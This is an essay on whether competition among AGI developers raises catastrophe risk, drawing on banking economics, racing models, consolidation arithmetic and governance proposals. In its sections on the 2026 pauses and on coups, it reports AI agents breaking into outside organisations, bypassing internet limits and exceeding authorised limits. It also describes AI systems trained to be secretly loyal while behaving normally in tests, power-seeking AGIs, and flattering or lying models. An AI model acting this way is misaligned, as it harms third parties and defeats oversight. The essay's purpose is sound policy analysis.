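Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) made the classic case that competition leads banks to take more risk. A bank protected from rivals can expect years of high profits, which it would lose if it failed. Economists call the value of those future profits the bank's charter value. Suppose a risky loan would earn a bank an extra 5 today but give it a 10 percent chance of failing. If its future profits are worth 100, the expected loss is 10, so the bank refuses the loan. If new rivals reduce those profits to 40, the expected loss is only 4, so the bank makes it.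 Deposit insurance makes this worse, because insured depositors have little reason to leave a risky bank.

Keeley studied large American banks as regulators loosened the limits on competition. Banks with more market power held more capital to absorb losses, and investors accepted lower interest on their large uninsured deposits, which suggests that investors saw them as safer. This is a correlation, though, and good management could make a bank both more valuable and safer.

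Boyd and De Nicoló's *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) pointed out that borrowers also choose how much risk to take. Suppose a business borrows 100 and can choose a project that returns 120 with a 95 percent chance or one that returns 122 with a 75 percent chance. If the project fails, it returns nothing and the lender bears the loss. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the business expects a profit of 14.25 from the safer project and 12.75 from the riskier one, so it chooses the safer one. If a bank with few rivals charges 15 percent, the expected profits are 4.75 and 5.25, so the business chooses the riskier one. Competition between banks lowers interest rates and can therefore make their loans safer.

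Lower rates also leave banks with less income from loans that are repaid. Martinez-Miera and Repullo included both effects in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010) and found that adding banks could first reduce the risk of failure and then raise it.

*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Zigraiova and Havranek, 2016) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that competition had an average effect on stability close to zero. The results varied with how the studies measured competition and stability. An average near zero could also hide large effects in opposite directions.

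Studies that identify cause more reliably tend to support Keeley. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) uses a nineteenth-century American rule that required founders of a national bank to raise twice as much capital if their town had more than 6,000 people. Banks in towns just below that limit faced a greater threat of new competitors. They lent more and helped the local economy grow, but they also took more risk and failed more often. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) examines the removal of barriers to banking between American states and also finds that competition made banks riskier.

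Charter value has a close parallel in AI, because a developer with a large business has more to lose from a disaster than a struggling one. Gan's model includes this loss. If fragmentation divided the same profits among more developers, each would have less to lose. Deposit insurance has a partial parallel too, because developers could cause harm that they wouldn't have to pay for.

Boyd and De Nicoló's argument carries over less well to AI, because it depends on what borrowers do when interest rates rise. Banks also don't compete for a single prize that goes to whoever arrives first, and new banks usually bring their own capital instead of dividing a fixed pool. The banking studies therefore support the claim that competition can weaken caution better than they support any estimate of how much splitting a fixed pool would weaken it.

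### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers address competition in their written policies. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI expresses concern about late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to AGI first.

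Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

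In February 2026, Anthropic made its commitment to pause development more dependent on its rivals. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy had promised a pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Such a lead may be rare because the leading models are so close in capability.

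These clauses fit the models well. OpenAI's clause follows the reasoning in Polborn's model, where developers match their least restrained rival. Anthropic's resembles the public-information version of *Racing to the Precipice*, where a developer with a larger lead can take more precautions.

A clause that allows less restraint doesn't show that a developer has used it or spends less on safety. A company that cared only about the public might also write one, since stopping alone could let a less careful developer take the lead. The clauses are good evidence that developers consider restraint a bigger disadvantage, or less useful, when rivals are close behind. They are weak evidence on whether ten rivals would matter more than two.

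### The pauses of 2026

Developers also paused some of their work in 2026 while their rivals kept going. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

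In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models, and pause testing and use that gave them access to tools (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Google announced a new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after that news.

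These decisions are evidence against the crudest version of the racing account, in which no developer can risk slowing down unless the others do. They are less of a problem for the models in this debate, which predict some caution, but too little. In the simplified model, each of five racing firms still puts almost three quarters of its resources into safety.

The developers also had selfish reasons to stop. An agent that breaks into other companies' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations, and businesses won't want to buy a model that ignores its limits. In the racing models, developers neglect harm to others, but much of the harm here would have fallen on the developer. Stronger evidence against the racing models would be a developer that held back a profitable and reliable model for many months, mainly because of a danger to the public, while a rival overtook it.

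OpenAI also lost fairly little by waiting. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, at most seven weeks after the planned release of GPT-6.1. In Gan's scenario, falling seven weeks behind two equal rivals would reduce a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 31 percent. A developer could easily accept that loss to avoid a scandal but still refuse to wait a year.

By then Anthropic and Google had each released another flagship model. OpenAI's restraint didn't lead its main rivals to stop releasing models, but the timing alone doesn't show whether either company used the delay to speed up or had already planned its release. The pauses also don't show whether a less fragmented industry would have stopped sooner or for longer, because the leading developers were the same before and after.

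## When does consolidation lower the risk?

In the abstract of their working paper, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. In the simplified model, having fewer equal developers always lowers conditional doom risk. But that model holds the resource pool fixed and includes every developer in the world, whereas an actual merger could enlarge the pool or leave some rivals out.

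### How far does consolidation have to go?

The table assumes that the remaining firms always split the same pool equally, and that doom is as bad for a firm as winning is good (d = 1).

| Change in the number of firms | Conditional doom risk | Fall in conditional risk | Total doom risk within 5 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to three | 27.3% → 25.0% | 2.3 points | 20.4% → 17.8% |
| Three to two | 25.0% → 22.1% | 2.9 points | 17.8% → 14.8% |
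| Two to one | 22.1% → 14.5% | 7.6 points | 14.8% → 7.5% |

The last merger matters most because of the contest effect. In a race between equal firms, each firm's rivals together have an 80 percent chance of winning when there are five firms, 67 percent when there are three and 50 percent when there are two. Most of the temptation therefore remains when five firms become three, and it disappears only when the last two merge.

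That last merger would face the most resistance under competition law. American regulators measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume that a merger is harmful if it raises this index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. A merger between two of five equal firms would raise it from 2,000 to 2,800, and one between the last two from 5,000 to 10,000. An exemption on safety grounds looks unlikely for now. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" even of requests for exemptions to coordinate on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

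Mergers also rarely leave firms of equal size, but in this model consolidation still lowers risk when sizes are uneven. If two of three equal firms merge, the new firm holds two thirds of the pool and chooses a speed share of 20.1 percent, while the smaller firm chooses 23.8 percent. Conditional risk is then 21.5 percent, slightly less than with two equal firms.

Consolidation that leaves more than one developer could raise the risk, if Polborn is right that the risk is highest with two developers when the prize is worth less than the loss from catastrophe. In one of his examples, consolidating five developers into two raises the risk from 4.5 to 6.7 percent, and only consolidating to one removes it.

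In Polborn's model, it also matters which developers merge, because the risk depends only on the one most willing to gamble. In the earlier example of two careful developers and a reckless one, the risk stays at 33 percent if the careful two merge. If one of them buys the reckless developer and keeps its own managers in charge, the risk falls to 6.7 percent. The risk does not fall if the reckless managers end up running the merged company.

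### What if the merged developer has more resources?

A merged developer could drop duplicate experiments, or train one large model on chips that previously trained two smaller ones. Investors might also give more money to a company with fewer rivals. Each of these increases the effective pool of resources, so AGI comes sooner.

In the simplified model, going from five firms to three lowers the total risk of doom within five periods only if the pool grows by less than about 35 percent. For going from three firms to two, the limit is about 63 percent. Going from two firms to one lowers the risk however much the pool grows, because a lone firm's conditional risk is at most 14.5 percent and falls as the firm gets richer, while the total risk with two firms is 14.8 percent.

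Whether the extra resources raise or lower conditional risk depends on the critical market size, which is 2 + 1/d in the simplified model. Two firms are below that size however bad doom is, so extra resources make them slightly more careful. Three firms are below it only if doom is less bad for a firm than winning is good.

According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The order matters because a government that supports five firms first, hoping they'll merge later, increases both conditional risk and speed in the meantime. Even in the right order, the plan suits someone who cares mostly about the long run. In the simplified model, going from five firms to two and then doubling the pool lowers conditional risk from 27.3 to 21.4 percent, but lowers total risk within five periods only from 20.4 to 18.8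 percent. Without the support, total risk would have fallen to 14.8 percent.

Requiring firms to spend the support on safety might not help. Each of the two firms in the model already spends 78 percent of its resources on safety, so it could accept a safety grant and shift the same amount of its own money from safety to speed. A developer that spent only 5 percent on safety, like the labs in Gan's scenario, would have much less to shift, so most of a large grant would add to its safety spending.

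Consolidation can also start a race by making companies large enough to compete. By the estimate of DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, ten Chinese companies sharing Huawei's expected 2026 output equally would each have too few chips to train a frontier model, but if they merged into three, each would have enough. This can't happen in the simplified model because a firm of any size can reach AGI there, at a rate proportional to its resources. If reaching AGI requires a minimum scale, dividing the resources among enough companies stops the race, and merging those companies can restart it. The argument for consolidation therefore applies to developers that could each reach the frontier alone.

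### Who stays outside the merger?

No government can merge every developer in the world. Suppose three American developers and one foreign developer each hold a quarter of the resources. In the simplified model, the conditional risk is 26.5 percent. If the three American developers merge, the risk falls to 20.7 percent. If the foreign developer joins too, it falls to 14.5 percent, so leaving out one developer with a quarter of the resources removes about half of the benefit.

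| Outsider's part of the pool | Merged developer's speed share | Outsider's speed share | Outsider's chance of arriving first | Conditional doom risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | – | – | 14.5% |
| 10% | 16.6% | 26.1% | 15% | 18.0% |
| 25% | 19.0% | 24.7% | 30% | 20.7% |
| 50% | 22.1% | 22.1% | 50% | 22.1% |

The overall risk falls as the outsider's share of the pool shrinks, because the outsider wins less often and the merged developer can be more careful. These effects outweigh the extra risks that a weaker outsider takes because it expects to gain less from the race.

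In Polborn's model, however, a national merger that leaves one foreign rival produces a race between two developers, which is usually the worst case.

It is hard to predict whether a merger would widen or narrow the lead over foreign rivals. Davidson and Hadshar, who examined whether Western AGI projects should merge, argue that the US has less incentive to race when its lead over China is bigger. Pooling Western chips could therefore speed up development at first and allow it to slow down later.

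But Davidson and Hadshar also list several ways the lead could shrink. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps faster, or by trying to slow the US down, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. A single project might be harder to steal from, but it would be a more tempting target. They are unsure whether centralising would increase racing between the two countries, but their best guess is that it would. A narrower lead would give the merged developer more reason to hurry.

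A wider lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. In the cautious equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leading firm pauses once it is far enough beyond the safe level of capability, and waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower races throughout, so a longer lead allows a longer pause. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that a project a government created to beat China might find it politically harder to stop at the crucial time, even with a bigger lead.

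Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of how long the lead would have to be. Without outside rivals, a single owner of all three labs would extend the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. The table shows the probability of catastrophe if the owner could use only part of that delay before an outsider overtook it.

| Delay beyond 18 months | Share of compute for capability research | Catastrophe probability |
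|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| 4 months | 25% | 66% |
| 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| 51 months | 0.06% | 6% |

If the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, stayed about four months behind throughout the takeoff period, a merged developer could use its lead to cut the risk by about nine percentage points, far fewer than 69. The gap might grow if the leader kept its best systems secret and used them for research, or shrink if the leader could no longer buy many more chips than its rivals. The table overstates the benefit of consolidation because it leaves out the danger from the outsider's own system.

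Open-weight developers can also shrink the prize for coming first. If customers can get a free model almost as good as the leader's, the leader earns less and labs have less reason to hurry. In Gan's scenario, halving the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain lowers the risk from 75 to 49 percent. A merger that put open-weight developers out of business would raise the prize again. But the merged company could not control what people do with models they have already downloaded.

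Foreign governments have their own reasons to continue developing AI. A model of international competition by RAND, an American research institute, suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster development. A domestic merger would do little to weaken those incentives unless it changed what those governments expected to gain or lose.

New companies could also replace the ones that merged. Suppose five firms become two, and then a newcomer arrives with as many resources as each of the two. Conditional risk rises back to 25 percent. Because the newcomer increases the pool of resources by half, total risk within five periods reaches 21.2 percent, more than the 20.4 percent before the mergers. To lower risk, consolidation therefore also needs barriers to entry.

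High costs might keep new competitors out. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) model a winner-takes-all contest in which every team pays for its research whether it wins or not. Only the most competitive teams take part, so they expect the number of teams to stay small. They propose taxing AI and using government purchasing to reduce the prize and raise the amount of research a team needs to compete. Their argument is more convincing for a newcomer starting from nothing than for one founded by senior staff from a leading developer, who bring knowledge their former employer has already paid for. A merger could push such people to leave.

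### Whose losses does a lone developer count?

A monopoly ends the race but still doesn't bear all the harm it could cause. In the simplified model, a lone firm's choice depends on how its own loss from doom compares with the prize.

| Loss from doom compared with the prize | Speed share, and conditional doom risk | Average wait for AGI (periods) | Total doom risk within 5 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
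| One third | 19.2% | 5.2 | 11.8% |
| Equal | 14.5% | 6.9 | 7.5% |
| Nine times | 4.1% | 24.1 | 0.8% |

The bottom row could describe a public planner who counts the deaths of people outside the company. The planner would accept a conditional risk of 4.1 percent, while a lone firm that weighs doom and the prize equally accepts 14.5 percent. That difference of 10.4 percentage points is almost as large as the 12.8-point reduction from going from five firms to one. The top row fits an owner who counts only the loss of a business worth a third of the prize, as in Gan's scenario. This owner would rush nearly as much as each of two competing firms that weigh doom and the prize equally.

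Gan's results show the same gap. The 6 percent risk under a common rule is the level that maximises the labs' joint profits, without counting everyone else's losses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* likewise notes that firms would find it easier to hold back if they counted the losses to society.

A planner wouldn't necessarily go more slowly, though. AGI could also bring the public large benefits that no company can charge for, such as cures for diseases. In the simplified model, the planner's choice depends on the ratio of the loss to the gain. If the public's loss and gain are both nine times the firm's, the planner makes the same choice as the lone firm. If the public's loss is only half its gain, the planner accepts a risk of 17.7 percent and a monopoly is too cautious. Someone who counts future generations among the losses of extinction will find that implausible, but this disagreement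 is about values and the size of the benefits, not the number of firms.

Patience also lowers the risk. A planner who discounts the future at a tenth of the firm's rate, and considers doom nine times as bad as the prize is good, would choose a 2.3 percent risk instead of 4.1 percent. Consolidating five companies into one wouldn't achieve this reduction if the remaining company were just as impatient.

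### Do monopolies innovate more slowly?

Economists have long disagreed about whether market power slows innovation. Slower innovation is usually a drawback of monopoly, but for AGI it could be a benefit if developers use the extra time to work on safety.

In 1962, Kenneth Arrow gave a reason to expect a monopoly to be slower to invent new products. Suppose a company earns 60 a year from its existing products, and a new product would earn 100 a year but make the old ones worthless. The company would gain only 40 a year by inventing it, while a newcomer with no existing products would gain 100. Economists call the monopoly's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

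We can add Arrow's argument to the simplified model by giving the industry an existing business that is worth half as much as the prize and that AGI would replace. A lone firm owns all of this business, so it lowers its speed share from 14.5 to 8.7 percent. Five firms that own a fifth each lower theirs only from 27.3 to 26.4 percent, because each has little to protect by waiting and a rival may end the old business anyway. Adding Arrow's argument therefore makes the last merger even more valuable.

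Consolidation lowers the risk much less if some competitors remain outside the merged company. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that a monopoly can have more to lose from a newcomer's success than the newcomer has to gain. Suppose the monopoly would earn 100 if it invented a product first and 20 if a newcomer did, while the newcomer would earn 40 if it came first and nothing otherwise. Coming first is then worth 80 to the monopoly and 40 to the newcomer, so the monopoly has more reason to hurry. A merged AGI developer that saw a serious foreign rival could be in this position.

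Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large companies with market power drive much of technical progress because they can pay for research out of their profits and expect to keep more of the rewards. Consolidation among AGI developers could also enlarge the pool of resources in this way. This is a good reason not to assume that a merged developer would be slow, but in the simplified model a richer lone firm also chooses a lower conditional risk.

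Philippe Aghion and four co-authors combined elements of both views in 2005. In their data on British firms, patenting was highest at intermediate levels of competition. Companies level with their rivals innovate to get ahead, so more competition encourages them. Companies far behind may give up when competition is fierce, because catching up would earn them little. Aamir Hashmi later found a mildly negative relationship between competition and patenting among American firms instead.

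If the upside-down U applied to AGI, consolidating a very competitive industry might speed up development at first, and only further consolidation would slow it down. Competition encourages innovation when firms are close in capability, as the leading developers are, so a merger among them seems more likely to slow them down than to speed them up. But this research measures competition mainly by profit margins and innovation by patents. We can't infer from it where three or seven AGI developers would be on the curve, or how they would divide their effort between speed and safety.

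### Would developers want to merge?

Even a merger that makes everyone safer won't happen voluntarily unless the owners gain from it. Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds showed in 1983 that the owners of merging companies may not gain. In their model, identical companies choose how much to produce, and a larger total output lowers the price. When two of them merge, the new company produces less than the two did, but the others respond by producing more and take much of the benefit.

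For example, if a monopoly would earn 100, three competing companies would earn 25 each. If two of them merge, the merged company earns 44.4, which is less than the 50 the two earned separately. The profit of the company that stayed out rises from 25 to 44.4. With five companies, four would have to merge just to break even.

An AGI race is different because the other firms don't necessarily speed up when the merged firm slows down. In the simplified model, if two of five firms merge, they lower their speed share from 27.3 to 24.6 percent, and the other three also slow slightly, to 27.0 percent. We assume that the prize is worth 100, that the owners of the two merged firms share it equally, and that every owner still suffers in full from doom. Each of the two groups of owners then expects to lose 8.5 instead of 9.4, so the merger is worthwhile for them. But each firm that stayed out expects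 to lose only 7.9, so it gains more than the firms that merged. Every developer may therefore prefer to wait for others to merge.

Leaders who believe their own company is the safest have a further reason to refuse a merger, unless they would run the merged company. Owners who expect their company to win won't want to share the gains equally.

In its Charter, which the programmer Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a like-minded, safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. The exact terms would depend on the case, but OpenAI gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. If the arrival rate is constant, an even chance over two years corresponds to a rate of about 35 percent a year and an average wait of just under three years.

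Consolidation by exit, in which one firm stops competing and joins another, could be valuable. In the simplified model, conditional risk would fall from 22.1 to 14.5 percent if one of two equal firms joined the other with all its resources, and from 25.0 to 21.5 percent if one of three did. Firms could also find it easier to set the terms in advance than to negotiate when both think they are about to win.

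The promise would be hard to apply to the industry of 2026, however. The Charter doesn't specify who decides whether a rival shares OpenAI's values or takes safety seriously enough. The leading models are so close that OpenAI could nearly always argue that no other project was ahead of it. And if rivals expected OpenAI's help once they looked likely to succeed within two years, they would have a reason to race toward that point, so the Charter could reduce racing in the final stage but increase it in the years before.

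The promise may also no longer hold. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in August 2026, but Altman had published new principles in April, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described as a rewrite. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reported that they don't mention stepping aside, and called the new position on competition a reversal of the 2018 one. A rival would be unwise to count on OpenAI's help, and a government that wanted developers to consolidate would need a stronger commitment.

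## What are the arguments against a single developer?

The racing models measure an industry by how soon AGI arrives and how likely it is to end in doom. They don't account for who would control a safe AGI, and they assume that a developer without rivals would be as good at safety work as one with several.

The most detailed discussion of these gaps is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an essay by Davidson and Hadshar for the research group Forethought. They define one project as a single organisation doing all the pre-training, the first stage of building a frontier model, so several companies under strict licensing wouldn't count. Getting to one project would mean merging the existing developers or shutting down all but the leader, and either would need the US government's involvement.

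### The case against one Western project

Davidson and Hadshar accept that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but they think the reduction might be small. Teams inside the merged project might still compete, and regulation could slow the companies even if they stayed separate.

They expect the race with China to get worse, partly because the decision to pool everything would persuade Chinese leaders that AGI matters more than anything else. One reader objected that China would respond to what American systems can do, not to how many companies build them. China might also be less alarmed if the US merged its developers to make AI safe. One of the essay's authors agreed that this would make a difference, but thought such a merger much less likely than one meant to beat China.

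Other readers saw an advantage in the bureaucracy that Davidson and Hadshar count as a drawback, because a slower project would have more time to make AGI safe. The extra time would lower conditional doom risk only if the project used it for safety work.

A single project might be harder to secure than several labs. It would be a more tempting target, and it might be attacked earlier, before its defences are ready. It could also employ more people who might leak secrets. Three labs with 100 employees each have 300 such people, while a national project might have 1,000. However, a single project would have fewer systems to defend, and more money and government help to defend them with.

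A critic answered with an example about stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Suppose a thief has a 50 percent chance of success against one project. Against three projects, the thief must divide the effort and has only a 33 percent chance with each. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent. For three projects to be safer than one, the chance per project would have to fall below about 21 percent. The example treats the attempts as independent and all thefts as equally harmful. One of the authors replied that the US government could probably protect between two and five projects to a high standard, and that what matters is whether each is secure enough.

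Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it is very unclear whether a single project would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They list several ways they could be wrong, including that governments might fail to regulate separate companies. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. One of the two later wrote about becoming more worried about racing after other conversations, but still thought that two projects were probably better than one, and that two were probably better than six.

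### How could one developer escape outside checks?

Anyone who tries to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse or warn others. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how advanced AI could remove that obstacle. In its scenario, the head of an AI company replaces employees with AI systems that follow orders. Those systems then train the next generation to be secretly loyal to the company head while behaving normally in tests. If the military later uses later versions of these secretly loyal systems to control weapons, the company head could command an armed force without anyone else knowing.

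A plot that relies on AI systems with hidden loyalties is harder to carry out when there are rival developers. Their experts and AI systems might detect a hidden loyalty, and a government that buys from several developers doesn't depend entirely on any one of them. If there is only one developer, outside auditors know far less than it does about how to hide such loyalties, and an audit by the developer itself would rely on AI systems that might be part of the plot. Every military system would also come from that developer.

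A sole developer would also have less reason to sell its best systems. It would still want revenue, but it could sell older models at a high price and keep the newest for itself. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to weaken everyone else, since companies, journalists and opposition parties would have poorer tools. One reader replied that people could wait a few years for the benefits. Davidson and Hadshar answered that the danger is the imbalance of power during those years.

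Forethought sees a serious risk of a coup even with a handful of equally capable companies. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the heads of AI companies to an American president, who can order a nuclear strike alone. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) cites concentrated power as a reason for public ownership, arguing that AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. Nationalisation doesn't have to mean a single project, though, because a government could take over several developers without merging them.

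### Could good governance prevent it?

In 2024, a US commission on relations with China recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US should do this, but sets out safeguards in case it does. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of new models. Staff and leaders could each trigger an emergency pause. Staff could also raise concerns through a representative who would keep them anonymous, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage.

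These rules would help against carelessness and a leader who still needs legal backing. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a project from ignoring the rules once it had enormous power. A company that mistreats its customers can lose them to a rival, but a monopoly's leaders can drop a rule whenever they have the political strength.

An international project might be harder for one leader to capture. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes one with nine founding members, including the US, Britain, Japan and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The US would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds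 of the founders.

The second requirement seems more important. Other investors could buy 23 percent of the shares, but shares held by companies would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23 percent and those votes lapsed, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 percent. It would then have a two-thirds majority without any other country's votes, but it would still need five of the other eight founders to agree.

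The proposal adds physical safeguards. All the founders would have kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be outside the US. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, so that no country could use them alone. These safeguards would hold up better than a voting rule if a founder broke its promises. But Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the proposal with fuller notes, concedes that the US might not accept the kill switches.

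The precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, member states voted in proportion to their use of the system, and a private American company managed it for the first 15 years. Intelsat shows that the US has accepted shared control of a valuable technology, but it is weaker evidence that the US would keep to the deal if the technology could make the country more powerful than all the other members combined. Forethought calls most of this work unfinished in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), and doesn't plan to take it further.

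A more modest design would centralise only pre-training and testing for catastrophic dangers. More than five companies would adapt the resulting models and compete to sell them. Only the central project could then advance the frontier, but it couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or choose how people use the technology. It would still have the most capable models first, and a hidden loyalty in those models could spread to every company's product.

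### Would a race concentrate power anyway?

If the winner of a race to AGI ends up in control of everything, keeping several developers only delays the concentration of power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that AI starts improving itself so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. Merging the developers would then reduce freedom much less than it seems to. It might even help, because governments could set the rules beforehand instead of accepting whoever finished first.

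The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of when the first AGI can shut out the second. They assume that each AGI seeks power for itself, but the timing would be similar if people were giving the orders. The first AGI succeeds if it can prepare an attack in less time than its rival needs to catch up and prepare a defence. Suppose the rival is seven weeks behind, about as long as recent models have typically stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index, and needs ten days to build its defence. The rival is then safe after 59 days, so an attack that takes 30 days to prepare would succeed but one that takes 90 would not.

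*Against racing to AGI* questions whether winning the race would let a country dominate the losers completely. *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos* sees no good reason why other developers would stay far behind Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The essay also warns that small groups can disrupt a country more easily when such abilities spread, so a short lead prevents coups that require a long one but makes coups by small groups more likely.

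Training costs could also reduce the number of developers without any policy, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that only one would remain. If AGI cost 100 to build and earned 250 in total, two developers could each build it, split the revenue and make a profit. They also suggest ways to stop a leader from getting too far ahead, such as making it sell the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. If such rules work, a race doesn't have to end with one winner, and the power lost through a merger counts against merging.

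### One safety approach or many?

A single developer may not discover its own mistakes. If its training method makes models look safe when they aren't, no rival is using a different method that might reveal the problem. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay thought this had happened in nuclear fusion, where supporters of one large reactor design won most of the public money for decades and better designs may have gone untested. Another reader instead blamed fusion's slow progress on poor materials and electronics.

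More developers also mean more chances for one of them to build something catastrophic. Diversity helps if one success can protect everyone, but not if one failure can destroy everyone. Suppose two developers' approaches each have a 20 percent chance of failing, independently of each other. The chance that both fail is 4 percent, and the chance that at least one fails is 36 percent, compared with a 20 percent chance of failure for a single developer.

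If one success is enough to protect everyone:

- One developer: the chance of catastrophe is 20%.
- Three developers: all three must fail, so it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe:

- One developer: the chance of catastrophe is 20%.
- Three developers: all three must succeed to avoid it, so it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 48.8%.

The effect of having several developers depends heavily on whether their failures are independent, because they could all miss the same flaw. If each of three developers had a 20 percent risk of failure, and half of that risk came from a flaw they all shared, the chance of catastrophe would be about 10 percent if all three had to fail to cause it and 37 percent if one failure were enough. If they shared every flaw, it would be 20 percent in both cases, regardless of the number of developers.

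The example also ignores racing. In the simplified model, the chance that the winner's AGI causes doom is 14.5 percent with one firm and 25 percent with three. If all three firms went on to build AGI and one success were enough to prevent doom, the risk would be 1.6 percent. If one failure were enough to cause doom, the risk would be 58 percent. So in this example, the risk depends more on what a single success or failure can do than on how racing affects each firm's care.

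One critic of Davidson and Hadshar compares building AGI to drawing balls from an urn in which some are deadly. The critic thinks attack is easier than defence, so a safe AGI that arrives three months before a dangerous one wouldn't help much. One of the authors replied that a single responsible developer could protect the rest by sharing a solution, by proving that standard training methods produce power-seeking AI, or by showing that careful development can be profitable. The critic gave these a 75, 30 and 20 percent chance, respectively, of making a meaningful difference to the risk, but doubted that companies would hand over valuable secrets. The author expects one good developer to matter more than one bad one for the next few years, but the reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world.

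Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many AGIs to one, even when most are dangerous. If only a tenth of AGIs share human values, they would rather have a large population in which a tenth side with humanity than a single AGI with a 10 percent chance of doing so. They admit that the argument weakens if the AGIs fight one another for long periods, since people could die in the fighting. The argument also holds only if the friendly tenth is strong enough to protect people, which contradicts the urn argument.

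A single developer could try to get the benefits of diversity by giving each approach to safety its own team, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. If three teams worked independently and the developer released a system only when one approach had clearly succeeded, it would face the 0.8 percent risk without three separate AGIs in the world. But it would have to recognise which approach had succeeded. The teams would share managers, data and probably the same underlying model, so their mistakes would be less independent than those of separate companies. A bad leader would also affect all the teams.

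### Do developers compete on safety?

Competition could make developers more careful if customers, employees and regulators rewarded safety. Supporters call this a race to the top. Customers might choose the more reliable model, researchers might move to the company that takes the danger more seriously, and regulators might require every company to match the safest one. A company would find it hard to insist that a precaution is impossible when a profitable rival already takes it.

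Competition for customers rewards safety only if customers care about it and can see it. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million and would bring in $30 million from new customers if they could all see that it worked. The developer would take it. But if only a quarter of those customers can tell, the precaution brings in $7.5 million, less than it costs, so the developer skips it. The safety customers see must also be the kind that prevents a catastrophe. A model that works well every day but would turn on its users once it had enough power would satisfy nearly all of them until it was too late to stop it.

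The evidence suggests that developers respond to problems people notice. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. But a reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay pointed out that several companies had released models that lied openly, and that many people, including the reader, switched to them because they were more capable. The reader also saw pressure on companies to publish safety policies, but thought the policies were weak and that companies rarely shared research relevant to their products.

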